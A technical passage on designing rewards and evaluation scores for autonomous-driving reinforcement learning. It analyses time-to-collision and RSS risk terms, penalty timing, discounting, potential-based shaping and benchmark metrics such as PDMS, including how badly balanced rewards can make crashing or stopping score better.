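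An exponential curve is a common compromise. The penalty exp(−TTC/β) is 1 at contact and falls to 0.37 at a TTC of β seconds. With β = 2, TTCs of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds give penalties of 0.22, 0.47 and 0.78. Any increase in TTC lowers the penalty, but the curve never reaches zero, so it penalizes even an ordinary approach to a slower car unless the designer adds a cut-off.

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this curve with β = 3 and a weight of 2 to train a system that controls several cars at a junction. The formula wrongly ignores the sign of the relative speed, so two cars 9 metres apart that are separating at 6 metres per second incur the same penalty as two that are closing at that speed. The cars could reduce the penalty by separating more slowly, which would not make them safer.

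*SceneFactory* sets the penalty to 0.10 divided by the shortest time-to-collision (TTC) with any neighbour, in seconds. It treats any TTC below 0.5 seconds as 0.5, which limits the penalty to 0.20, so its separate cap of 0.35 has no effect.

A second term treats the road edge as an obstacle. It applies the same formula to the nearest piece of edge within 40 metres ahead, with 0.07 in place of 0.10. Its cap of 0.40 is also redundant, since the floor limits the penalty to 0.14. Unlike a drivable-area test, the term gives a graded warning before the car leaves the road. However, it can produce false alarms on bends, where the edge is straight ahead of a driver who is about to steer. At 10 metres per second with the edge 15 metres away, the penalty is 0.047 per step even though nothing is wrong.

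The table compares these curves with a logarithmic one from the study described next. Each penalty is shown as a share of its curve's maximum because the weights differ.

| TTC | Threshold at 2 s | exp(−TTC/2) | Yu and colleagues, exp(−TTC/3) | *SceneFactory*, 1/TTC | Logarithm, zero from 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 s | 1 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
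| 0.5 s | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |

The 1/TTC curve applies most of its penalty when TTC is below one second and penalises ordinary traffic little. The logarithmic curve reaches two thirds of its maximum penalty at 1.5 seconds, so it encourages earlier braking but will also penalise more situations that would have ended safely.

### A risk term built on RSS

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) builds a dense risk term from RSS distances. At every step, the term adds two equally weighted penalties, one for being physically close to another vehicle or obstacle and one for being too close given the speeds. Only the neighbour with the highest risk counts.

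Both penalties use an ellipse-shaped field around the other vehicle:

penalty = [ (x/X)^p + (y/Y)^q + 1 ]^(−4)

Here x and y are the lengthwise and sideways clearances, measured from the point where the vehicles would touch, and X and Y are the desired clearances. The powers p and q are 2 or 4, depending on how the vehicles meet. The penalty is 1 at contact. For a car directly behind another, where p is 4, the penalty is 0.78 at half the desired clearance, 0.06 at the full clearance and nearly 0 beyond it.

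The measure of physical closeness uses fixed desired clearances of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The measure that accounts for speed uses the RSS formula to set the desired lengthwise clearance. With the paper's parameters, a car following another at 4 metres per second should keep 4.7 metres away, and a car approaching a stationary obstacle at that speed should keep 5.7 metres away. Two vehicles approaching head-on should keep 11.3 metres apart, because the formula includes both stopping distances.

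Anyone reusing the formula should set negative clearances to zero, which the printed version does not do. For a car straight ahead in the same lane, the sideways clearance is negative because the two vehicles' widths overlap. The formula raises this clearance to an even power, which turns it into a large positive number and leaves almost no penalty for a car directly ahead, where the penalty matters most.

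Where paths cross, TTC replaces the ellipse. Abouelazm and colleagues draw a circle around each vehicle, assume that both accelerate towards each other as hard as they can, and calculate when the circles would touch. The penalty is −log₁₀(TTC/7), which is zero at 7 seconds or more and reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.7 seconds. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide has a circle with a radius of almost 2.5 metres, so two such cars side by side in neighbouring lanes would already count as touching. This is tolerable at a crossing but would cause constant false alarms on a multi-lane road.

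Three policies were trained in CARLA with the same learning method but different rewards, then tested at three unfamiliar junctions without traffic lights. The simplest reward covered progress and traffic rules. The second added driving style and comfort, and the complete reward also included the risk term.

| | Progress and rules | With style and comfort | With the risk term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, half traffic | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
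| Collisions, full traffic | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road, half traffic | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| Left the road, full traffic | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Reached the goal, half traffic | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| Reached the goal, full traffic | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The paper's summary gives an average fall in collisions of 21 percent. This is a fall of 21 percentage points compared with the reward that had style and comfort terms, or a relative reduction of about 40 percent. The policy's average speed in full traffic fell only from 2.91 to 2.78 metres per second, so it did not reduce collisions just by slowing down.

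In full traffic, the share of drives ending in a collision fell by 23.9 percentage points, but the share ending off the road rose by 12.8 points. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this as a slight increase and a necessary trade-off. A likelier explanation is a gap in the reward, because the risk term covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, so a policy can lower its risk by swerving towards the edge. *SceneFactory*'s road-edge term could fill that gap. The experiment also had no policy trained with an ordinary TTC penalty, so it shows that a risk term helps, but not that the RSS version is better than a simpler one.

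### Safety Potential

TTC assumes that everyone continues in a straight line, which is wrong on a roundabout. Safety Potential instead measures how much the likely paths of two road users overlap. The idea comes from NVIDIA's Safety Force Field model. Each vehicle has a claimed set, the area it would pass through while carrying out its safe response, such as braking to a stop. The potential is zero if two claimed sets do not overlap, and otherwise grows with the size of the overlap.

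Calculating a claimed set normally requires knowing how the vehicle would respond. Suk and colleagues trained a network to predict every vehicle's accelerations from its state and a map, then used these predictions to calculate the sets. They blurred the edges of each set so the potential would change smoothly as the vehicles moved, which also makes it suitable as a reward.

*Predictive Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles Using Safety Potential* (2025), from the same university, turned the idea into a dense reward. The reward uses the overlap predicted over a short horizon, weighted by time. On a CARLA roundabout, the policy trained with it collided in 3 percent of drives, compared with 10.25 percent with a TTC reward, 12.5 percent with a distance reward, and 21.75 percent with no near-miss term. Success rates fell in the same order, from 94 percent to 78 percent.

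The TTC reward alone therefore achieved about three fifths of the reduction in collisions, and forecasting the paths achieved the rest. Forecasting suits roundabouts because vehicles on them are always turning, so it may help less on straight roads. The advantage also depends on the forecast being accurate. If a driver leaves the roundabout without signalling and the forecast has them continuing round, the score penalises an overlap that never occurs.

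### Hard cases

The table applies the four basic measures to some awkward situations, using the RSS parameters from the motorway example.

| Situation | TTC | Required deceleration | PET | RSS following distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars at 30 m/s, 5 m apart | Infinite | 0 | 0.17 s | 79 m, violated |
| A van crosses 0.4 s behind the ego vehicle | Infinite | 0 | 0.4 s | Does not apply |
| A pedestrian stands 1 m from the ego vehicle's path | Infinite | 0 | None | Does not apply |
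| A child stands hidden behind a parked van | Infinite | 0 | None | Does not apply |
| The ego vehicle creeps at 2 m/s towards a car stopped 3 m ahead | 1.5 s | 0.67 m/s² | None | 2.4 m, satisfied |

If the van and the ego vehicle cross paths at constant speeds without colliding, TTC is infinite throughout, however narrow the miss, whereas PET does register a narrow miss. *PRISA* therefore recommends TTC for following and a predicted form of PET for crossings and for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Prediction also removes the delay, because the score can estimate both arrival times while the ego vehicle is still approaching. However, if the van brakes hard to let the ego vehicle through, it arrives late, so PET is long and the encounter looks safe. Adding the van's required deceleration would reveal the hard braking.

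The danger from a pedestrian at the kerb depends on what the pedestrian does next. Suppose the ego vehicle is 10 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second when the pedestrian starts walking towards its path at 1.5 metres per second. In one step, TTC drops from infinity to 1 second and the required deceleration rises from zero to 5 metres per second squared. The penalty comes when only hard braking can help, and it does not measure the actual mistake, which was approaching too fast.

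A penalty that assumes every pedestrian is about to step out solves this but causes constant false alarms. The planners tested in *HABIT* already braked needlessly in most cases where pedestrians were just standing about, and such a penalty would encourage more of it. A better compromise is a small penalty that depends on both speed and sideways distance, so that passing at 1 metre is penalised more at 50 km/h than at 20 km/h. Abouelazm and colleagues instead use a fixed sideways clearance, and their risk term does not cover pedestrians.

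When a road user may be hidden, the score has to depend on what the ego vehicle can see rather than on the traffic. *Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) assumes the worst case and checks whether the ego vehicle could either stop before the area where the paths cross or get through with enough time to spare. If it can do neither, it gets the worst risk reward, −1, whether or not anyone appears. The most dangerous vehicle determines the total.

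With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car at 10 metres per second needs 17.5 metres to stop. If the hidden area begins 12 metres ahead, the car fails the stopping test. At 7 metres per second it needs 9.6 metres and passes. The policy therefore learns to slow down at blind corners, even if nobody emerges from most of them. Slowing down lengthens trips, and if the designer assumes a fast enough hidden vehicle, the ego vehicle may never pull out.

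Short gaps are normal in dense, slow traffic. A car creeping towards a stopped one can violate a 2-second TTC threshold even though light braking would stop it in time. Required deceleration and RSS both correctly classify this as safe. A designer who prefers TTC can ignore violations below a certain closing speed, or count them only when the required deceleration is also high.

The number of neighbours also affects the penalty. Yu and colleagues sum the penalties for all nearby pairs, so four neighbours at a TTC of 6 seconds add up to a larger penalty than one at 2 seconds. FutureRisk combines the neighbours' risks as if they were independent chances of harm. Ten neighbours with a risk of 0.05 each produce a total of 0.40, which is why Luo and colleagues compare paths only in scenes with the same surrounding traffic. Counting only the most dangerous neighbour prevents this accumulation,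 but moving away from the others then doesn't reduce the penalty.

In a queue, a penalty for standing still can outweigh the near-miss penalty. *SceneFactory* deducts 0.05 per step when a vehicle is slower than 1 metre per second, the same as for a TTC of 2 seconds. Behind a stationary car, a policy therefore scores better by creeping forward at just over 1 metre per second than by waiting, until the gap is about 2 metres.

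Strict safety distances cause the opposite problem. Suk and colleagues compared policies on a small-town map with 50 other cars, in drives of up to 5,000 steps. In orderly traffic, a policy restricted by RSS reached an average of 0.30 destinations per drive, against 0.92 for CARLA's built-in driver and 1.40 for their own policy based on Safety Potential. In the most aggressive traffic, the RSS policy went longest without an accident, at 2,594 steps against 1,886 for the Safety Potential policy, but reached fewer than half as many destinations. In such traffic, other cars keep cutting into the gap, leaving the ego vehicle too close through no fault of its own. Once the distance is too short, RSS requires only a proper response, such as braking. A score can likewise penalise the ego vehicle for closing the gap or failing to restore it, but not for another car cutting in.

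## Spreading the score over time steps

A near-miss measure gives a value at every moment of a drive, and the designer must decide how to combine these values. The same rule can produce very different driving depending on whether the score penalizes a violation once or at every step it lasts.

### Charging once or for as long as it lasts

Suppose the ego vehicle crosses into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van. A one-off penalty of 5 is the same whether the vehicle stays there for one second or twenty, so once it has crossed, the score doesn't reward returning sooner. If there are two vans, the vehicle is penalized twice if it returns to its lane between them, but only once if it stays in the oncoming lane until it has passed both. A penalty of 0.1 per step, at ten steps a second, deducts 1 point for every second in the wrong lane and so rewards an early return.

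Per-step penalties suit violations that get worse the longer they last, such as speeding, close following and driving on the wrong side. They work badly for red lights because they encourage a car that has entered on red to speed up across the junction. With 0.1-second steps, a car crossing a 20-metre junction is penalised for 40 steps at 5 metres per second but only 20 steps at 10. Collisions have the same problem if the simulator lets vehicles pass through each other, because a faster crash is penalised for fewer steps. A car 4.5 metres long that drives across a stationary car 2 metres wide overlaps it for 6.5 metres, which takes 13 steps at 5 metres per second and about 3 at 20.

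Some rewards instead penalize the change in a violation. The original CARLA reward, as described by Knox and colleagues, subtracts twice the change in the share of the car that overlaps the pavement. A car loses 2 points when it drives fully onto the pavement and regains them when it drives off. Apart from the effect of discounting, a car that takes a short cut along the pavement therefore receives no net penalty, as long as it leaves before the rollout ends.

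A benchmark can also average the score over time steps. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes how HUGSIM, a simulator built from reconstructed real scenes, does this. A collision or a departure from the road sets the score to zero only for the steps in which it happens. HUGSIM then averages the steps and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed. A car that spends 10 of 200 steps off the road loses at most 5 percent of its average, whereas in PDMS a single such step sets the whole score to zero.

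### The length of the time step

A penalty of 0.1 per step costs 1 point a second at ten steps a second, 3 points at thirty and 0.2 at two. A one-off collision penalty stays the same, so changing the step length changes how many seconds of close following equal one crash. To prevent this, the designer can set a rate per second and multiply it by the step length Δt:

penalty per step = rate × Δt

One-off penalties need no such scaling, but the discount factor has to change with the step length. A factor of 0.99 for 0.1-second steps corresponds to 0.99³, or about 0.970, for 0.3-second steps.

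Rowe and colleagues trained a policy by self-play with 0.3-second steps. They multiply their reward terms for progress, lane position and reversing by Δt, but not those for comfort and speeding, which can also last for many steps. In their setting for careful driving, the comfort penalty is 0.05 per step for each limit the car exceeds, so braking too hard for 0.9 seconds (three steps) gives a total penalty of 0.15. With 0.1-second steps, the penalty for the same braking would be 0.45, while the reward for progress would stay the same.

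Another solution is to keep the simulator's step fixed and vary only how often the policy acts. Knox and colleagues describe a CARLA project by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka that calculates the reward every 0.1 seconds, while the policy chooses an action only every 0.4 seconds. The policy receives the sum of the four rewards, so the undiscounted total for a given drive doesn't depend on how often the policy acts.

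Published papers often omit the details needed to check any of this. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a rollout.

### When crashing is cheaper

Suppose a simulation runs at ten steps a second and deducts 0.1 points for each step a car spends following too closely. A collision deducts 10 points and ends the rollout. A car that follows a truck too closely for 20 seconds loses 20 points. If it instead hits the truck after one second, it loses 1 point for following too closely and 10 for the crash, so it scores 9 points higher by crashing early.

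A car that drops back after two seconds gets a total penalty of only 2, so a policy that can keep its distance scores better by doing so than by crashing. But early in training the policy may not have learned to drop back, and in dense traffic other cars may keep cutting into the gap. A policy that can't avoid further penalties by driving better can still avoid them by ending the rollout.

Published rewards have the same imbalance. Chen and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.1 points every 0.1 seconds to encourage a quick arrival, and 10 points for a collision. A car stuck behind a queue that never clears loses 50 points by the 50-second time limit, or about 29 after discounting, while a car that hits the one in front at once would lose 10.

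Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, subtract 3.5 for a collision and 0.75 for each step off the road. They made the collision penalty larger so that the policy would prioritize avoiding collisions. However, the simulator removes a car that collides, so the collision penalty applies only once, while the off-road penalty accumulates. Five steps off the road add up to a penalty of 3.75, so on these two terms alone, a car that cannot get back onto the road within five steps is penalized less if it hits something.

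The simplest remedy is to make the collision penalty larger than the maximum total of the per-step penalties. It would have to exceed 20 in the truck example and 600 for a ten-minute route. Alternatively, the designer can penalize a crashed car as if it had spent every remaining step following too closely. The total penalty for a crash after one second is then 1 + 10 + 19 = 30 points, which is 10 more than for following closely to the end. This difference is the same whenever the crash happens.

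Capping the close-following penalty also works. If the cap is 5 points per rollout and the crash penalty is 10, crashing always scores worse than following closely. But after five seconds, staying close adds no further penalty.

The designer could also reverse the sign and give the car 0.1 points for each step at a safe distance. A car that is too close then earns nothing, which is still better than losing 10 points. But this rewards longer trips. An extra minute can earn the car up to 60 more points, so the reward for progress or arrival has to outweigh them.

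### What happens to the car after a violation

Many simulators end the rollout at a collision, and CaRL also ends it at other serious violations. The car then loses more than the stated penalty, because it also loses any reward it could have earned later. Knox and colleagues describe a CARLA reward by Toromanoff and colleagues that gives at most 1 point per step and subtracts 1 when a rollout ends in a violation. With their discount factor of 0.99, a car that drives perfectly can expect up to 100 more points, so the reward it loses can be up to 100 times the penalty. But a car that has strayed to the edge of its lane and points the wrong way can do better by ending the rollout, because it loses 1 point once instead of up to 1 point at every step.

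Ending the rollout also prevents the policy from practising what it should do next. In the project by Chen and colleagues, a rollout ends when the car's centre is more than 2 metres from its route, so the policy gets no experience of steering back from further away.

Some designers end rollouts early to save time on drives that have already failed. Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, stop a vehicle once its goal lies behind it. Otherwise, a car level with its goal but one lane over might swerve across at the last moment. The penalty for missing the goal grows with the distance to it, so a car that turns away early is penalized more than one that narrowly misses.

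When a policy drives many cars in the same scene, the simulator also needs a rule for handling crashed cars. GPUDrive, in the setup used by Hu and colleagues, removes them, and *SceneFactory* moves them far outside the scene. For a crashed car, this is the same as ending the rollout, but it also clears the road for the other cars. They never have to steer round a wreck or avoid a pile-up, and a crash at a bottleneck can even let the queue behind it move.

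Rowe and colleagues instead halt a car in place when it collides, leaves the road or runs a red light. It becomes an obstacle, so the other cars learn to deal with stationary vehicles in awkward places. The designer has to apply the penalty only once, because a car frozen off the road still meets the condition for it at every later step. With a penalty of 3 and 66 steps to go, one mistake would otherwise subtract about 200 points.

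The last option is to let the car keep driving after a collision. Qiu and colleagues give collisions no physical effect and rely on the penalty alone. The policy may then learn to collide whenever doing so loses fewer points than avoiding the collision. If waiting in a queue loses 15 points and driving through it loses 10, driving through gives the higher score.

Letting cars keep driving after a collision is more useful in testing, because it measures reaching the goal separately from avoiding crashes. *SceneFactory* ends a car's drive at a collision during training but tests its policies in an "invincible mode" that records violations without stopping the car. When one policy was transferred to a simulator with simpler vehicle physics, 99.5 percent of its cars reached their goals, but 48.2 percent had a collision.

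A time limit must be treated differently from a violation, because otherwise a policy could gain by delaying a crash until just after the limit. The usual solution is to let the critic estimate the return beyond the limit. Knox and colleagues describe a project, LeTS-Drive, that instead excludes rollouts that reach its 120-second limit from the critic's training, which they note makes the critic somewhat optimistic.

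### How discounting changes the balance

With a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.1-second steps, a penalty 5 seconds ahead counts for about 61 percent of its value, and one 20 seconds ahead for about 13 percent. A manoeuvre that gains 2 points now and leads to a certain 10-point penalty 20 seconds later therefore looks worthwhile, because the penalty counts for only 1.3 points.

Published discount factors and step lengths differ greatly. The table shows how much of a penalty remains under five combinations of the two. CIRL is a driving system by Liang and colleagues that Knox and colleagues reviewed.

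| Discount factor and step | 1 s ahead | 5 s ahead | 20 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 at 0.1 s (CIRL) | 35% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 0.99 at 0.033 s (*SceneFactory*) | 74% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 0.99 at 0.1 s | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 0.99 at 0.4 s (Chen and colleagues) | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| 0.999 at 0.3 s (Rowe and colleagues) | 99.7% | 98% | 94% |

CIRL subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian and rewards speed in kilometres per hour at every step. To brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h has to start about 2 seconds before it would otherwise hit a stopped car. At that point the collision penalty counts as about 12 points, less than the 30 the car earns in one step at that speed. The penalty counts for more as the crash gets closer, but by then the car has to brake hard to stop in time.

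Discounting also affects whether crashing early scores better than continuing to drive. In the truck example, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the total penalty for 20 seconds of close following from 20 points to 8.7, which is less than the 10-point penalty for an immediate crash. With a factor of 0.999, the total is 18.1, so crashing scores better again. A designer who raises the discount factor to give later events more weight can therefore restore the incentive to crash early.

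Knox and colleagues regard discounting as an aid to training rather than part of the goal, and leave it out when they compare the returns of whole drives. A designer should compare a few sample drives with and without discounting. If careful driving scores higher than a crash only without discounting, training with the discount will still favour the crash.

### Potential-based shaping

Because crashes and arrivals are rare, designers often add extra reward to guide learning, and Knox and colleagues found such shaping in most of the driving rewards they surveyed. The risk is that the policy pursues the extra reward at the expense of good driving. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a rough estimate of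 how good that state is. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Over a rollout, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens to every later potential except the last. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the drive started, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

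Suppose the potential is −4 whenever time to collision is below 2 seconds and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.99. A car that gets too close immediately loses 3.96 points. It gains 0.04 for each step it stays there and 4 when it drops back. The 0.04 gains offset the discounting of the later 4-point gain, so the discounted total is zero and tailgating earns no net reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people sometimes wrongly assume a car returning to the same state collects no shaping reward along the way.

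The shaping gives the policy feedback as soon as the danger begins, rather than at the crash, but it doesn't make the best policy any more cautious. If the designer wants the car to keep its distance even when no collision would follow, perhaps because close following frightens passengers, near-misses need a penalty separate from the shaping.

The potential must be zero in every state that ends the drive. Suppose it is 10 times the share of the route completed, and the penalty for a crash is 5. Ignoring the discount, a car that crashes 90 percent of the way along has collected 9 points. If the crash state keeps its potential of 9, the return is +4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked. If its potential is zero, the last step subtracts the 9 points and the return is −5. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each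 step subtracts the potential added by the previous one, but no step follows the final state to subtract its potential. The potential must also be zero on arrival, so arrival needs a separate reward.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that in a task that rewards only reaching the goal, this condition gives every failed attempt from the same start the same return, however close it came. The paper's method keeps non-zero potentials at the end to speed up learning, but gives up the guarantee. In a driving score, non-zero final potentials would give partial credit for crashing near the destination.

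According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A bad potential can still slow learning, and the guarantee covers only the best possible policy, not the policy reached after limited training.

The practical gain may be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a simulated humanoid robot and found that it barely sped up learning compared with ordinary shaping. The results depended less on the size of the added terms, though, which made the terms easier to tune. With GRPO, the method has no effect if each path gets a single score. All the paths in a group start from the same state, so the shaping adds the same constant to each score, and subtracting the group's mean removes it.

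### Why a lane-centre bonus is different

By contrast, a plain bonus of 0.1 for every step the car spends in the centre of its lane can make a dangerous pass the better choice. If the car comes up behind a cyclist, moving out to pass takes 4 seconds and forfeits 4 points. Staying in the centre and squeezing past might carry a 10 percent chance of a collision with a 10-point penalty, an expected loss of only 1 point. If the designer instead gives the lane centre a potential of 1, the car loses a point when it moves out and regains it when it moves back. The shaping then cancels out, and the two choices differ only in the risk of hitting the cyclist.

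The same thing happened in a racing project by Jaritz and colleagues, which Knox and colleagues discuss. The reward fell with distance from the middle of the track, although the fastest line through a bend normally uses the track's full width. Jaritz and colleagues acknowledged that their cars missed the best line partly because they always steered towards the centre.

A plain bonus also adds up with every step, even when the car isn't moving. *SceneFactory* gives up to 0.08 points per step for good lane position, which is more than its 0.05 penalty for standing still. A car parked in the middle of its lane, facing the right way, therefore gains 0.03 per step. Over a 50-second rollout of 1,500 steps, that adds up to 45 points, the same as the reward for reaching the goal. Discounting limits the total to 3, and driving earns 2 points per metre, so a policy with a clear road still earns more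 by moving, although the penalty no longer makes standing still a net loss.

A designer who needs a plain bonus to get learning started can also remove it later. Qiu and colleagues reward progress towards the goal with a term that resembles a difference in potential, but they divide it by speed and limit its size, so the guarantee doesn't apply. During training, they reduce this term to zero and raise the penalties for collisions, road edges and missed goals to 2.69 times their starting values. Without this schedule, the success rate fell from 96.3 to 83.9 percent and collisions with the road edge rose from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The schedule also made traffic denser as training went on, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward changes.

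## Combining progress, safety and comfort into one number

The designer now has values for progress, near-misses, violations and comfort, and has to merge them into one score. The method decides how much safety a policy can give up in exchange for progress. Published scores use five:

- A weighted sum adds the terms, so enough progress can make up for any violation.
- A product with gates multiplies the rest of the score by factors that fall to zero at a serious violation.
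- Termination lets the car collect progress until it commits a serious violation, then ends the rollout.
- A layered score gives credit for progress only if the drive has met the safety conditions.
- A strict order of priority compares two drives on the most important rule, and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

Many scores mix these methods. PDMS, for example, is a weighted sum inside a product.

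### CARLA's driving score

For each route, CARLA computes

driving score = R × P

where R is the share of the route completed and P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1. In the current version,

P = 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ)

where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is that type's coefficient. In earlier versions, each infraction multiplied P by a fixed factor. The factors in version 1.0 were 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting another vehicle.

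CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because participants had found that they could score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. Suppose a planner hits another vehicle once in every quarter of the route. Under the old formula, it scores 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.18 if it stops halfway and 0.6⁴ = 0.13 if it finishes. Under the new formula, with a coefficient of 0.7 chosen for illustration, it scores 0.21 if it stops halfway and 0.26 if it finishes. If a planner commits infractions at a steady rate, its new score rises with distance. A planner can still score higher by stopping early if the last stretch is unusually dangerous.

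Repeated multiplication also made scores on long routes very low. Jaeger and colleagues simulated a planner that handles 84 percent of dangerous scenarios, on routes with about 90 of them. If each failure multiplied the score by 0.65, a typical factor, the planner would average 0.6 points out of 100.

### PDMS and EPDMS

NAVSIM's original score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The extended version, which Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, write out with its numerical weights, is

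EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

after the human filter has waived any term that the human driver failed.

| Term | What it measures | Possible values | In PDMS | In EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | No at-fault collision | 0, 0.5, 1 | Factor | Factor |
| DAC | Staying on the drivable area | 0, 1 | Factor | Factor |
| DDC | Driving in the right direction | 0, 0.5, 1 | Absent | Factor |
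| TLC | Obeying traffic lights | 0, 1 | Absent | Factor |
| EP | Progress relative to a reference planner | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| TTC | No short time to collision at any step | 0, 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 5 |
| C | Comfort along the planned path | 0, 1 | Weight 2 | Absent |
| LK | Keeping near the lane centre | 0, 1 | Absent | Weight 2 |
| HC | Comfort, including the motion before the plan starts | 0, 1 | Absent | Weight 2 |
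| EC | Agreement between successive plans | 0, 1 | Absent | Weight 2 |

When the reference planner can cover less than 5 metres in a scene, Dauner and colleagues discard low or negative progress values, so a car in a stationary queue does not lose points for not moving.

NAVSIM's second version also multiplies scores across two stages. Cao and colleagues score the planner first on the recorded scene, then on several rendered scenes that start near where the car might be four seconds later. They average the second-stage scores, giving most weight to the scenes that start closest to where the first plan ended, and multiply that average by the first-stage score. A planner that scores 0.9 in both stages therefore gets 0.81.

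Both benchmarks combine the terms within each scene and then average over scenes, so the final score can't be recomputed from the average of each term. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a PDMS of 95.1 out of 100 for a planner called DriveSTA, but putting the planner's average terms into the formula gives 94.2. The actual score is higher because failures tend to occur in the same scenes, and a scene that already scores zero can't lose more points.

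Averaging over scenes also weakens the gates, because progress in other scenes can offset a crash, which no amount of progress can do within a single scene. *Driving on Registers* reports a score of 94.8 for the human drivers, and DriveSTA scored higher, at 95.1. The human drivers had no at-fault collisions or road departures and lost points almost entirely on progress, which averaged 87.5. DriveSTA averaged 92.9 on progress but only 99.2 on each of the two gates, so it crashed or left the road in one or two scenes out of a hundred. The comparison favors the human drivers, because NAVSIM had already removed the scenes in which they scored below 0.80.

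*Driving on Registers* also makes gates stricter when a planner uses predicted scores to choose a path, by raising each predicted gate to a power. The true value of NC is usually 0 or 1, but a network predicts something in between, such as 0.95. Suppose one path has a predicted NC of 0.99 and scores 0.85 on the weighted terms, while another has a predicted NC of 0.95 and scores 0.92. With a power of 1, the second path wins by 0.87 to 0.84. With a power of 10, the setting used for NAVSIM's second version, the first wins by 0.77 to 0.55. The planner with the retuned weights chose shorter and more passive paths.

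### Four paths, several scores

Suppose a planner can choose between four smooth paths that all stay on the road. The careful one makes 0.9 of the attainable progress. The fast one makes full progress but passes another car with a very short time to collision. The third stands still, although the road is clear. The fourth covers 0.6 of the attainable progress and then hits a car. Their PDMS values are

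- careful: (5 × 0.9 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.958
- fast, with a near-miss: (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.583
- standing still: (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.583
- crash: 0

The near-miss and standing still get the same score because progress and time to collision have the same weight, but few people would call them equally bad. A car standing still on a clear road is useless and may annoy the drivers behind it, whereas a near-miss puts someone in danger. If these were the only two options, a trivial difference could decide between them, such as the stationary car creeping forward by a metre.

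The equal weights are useful because, among smooth paths that pass both gates, a path with a near-miss can at best tie with a path without one, however much progress it makes. If progress had a higher weight, some paths with near-misses would outscore slow but safe ones.

The comfort term can weaken the incentive to avoid a near-miss. A car that avoids the near-miss by braking hard enough to fail the comfort test scores (5·EP + 5) / 12. To outscore a car that drives smoothly but has the near-miss, it must make more than 0.4 of the attainable progress. In EPDMS, an emergency stop can fail both comfort tests, which raises this threshold to 0.8. The problem is smaller if the reference planner also has to stop, because the attainable progress is then lower.

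The table scores the same paths in four other ways. nuPlan's closed-loop score, which PDMS imitates, has an additional gate that sets the score to zero if the car gets stuck. It gives progress and time to collision a weight of 5 each, speed-limit compliance 4 and comfort 2. The two weighted sums start with progress and subtract 2 for a crash. They also subtract a penalty for a short time to collision, 0.05 in one sum and 0.5 in the other, and the crashing path receives both this penalty and the one for a crash. The layered score is 1 plus progress for a path with no collision or near-miss, and 0 for any other path.

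| Path | PDMS | nuPlan | Sum, near-miss costs 0.05 | Sum, near-miss costs 0.5 | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
| Fast, with a near-miss | 0.583 | 0.688 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0.583 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 | −1.45 | −1.90 | 0 |

nuPlan breaks the tie in favour of the near-miss. The layered score breaks it in favour of standing still, but creates another tie between the near-miss and the crash. With a weighted sum, the result depends on the numbers. At a cost of 0.05 the near-miss is the best of the four paths, at 0.5 it falls behind careful driving, and at anything above 1 it would fall behind standing still. This flexibility is the main attraction of a sum, and also its main risk, since a designer who changes one weight can reorder paths that have nothing to do with the problem being fixed.

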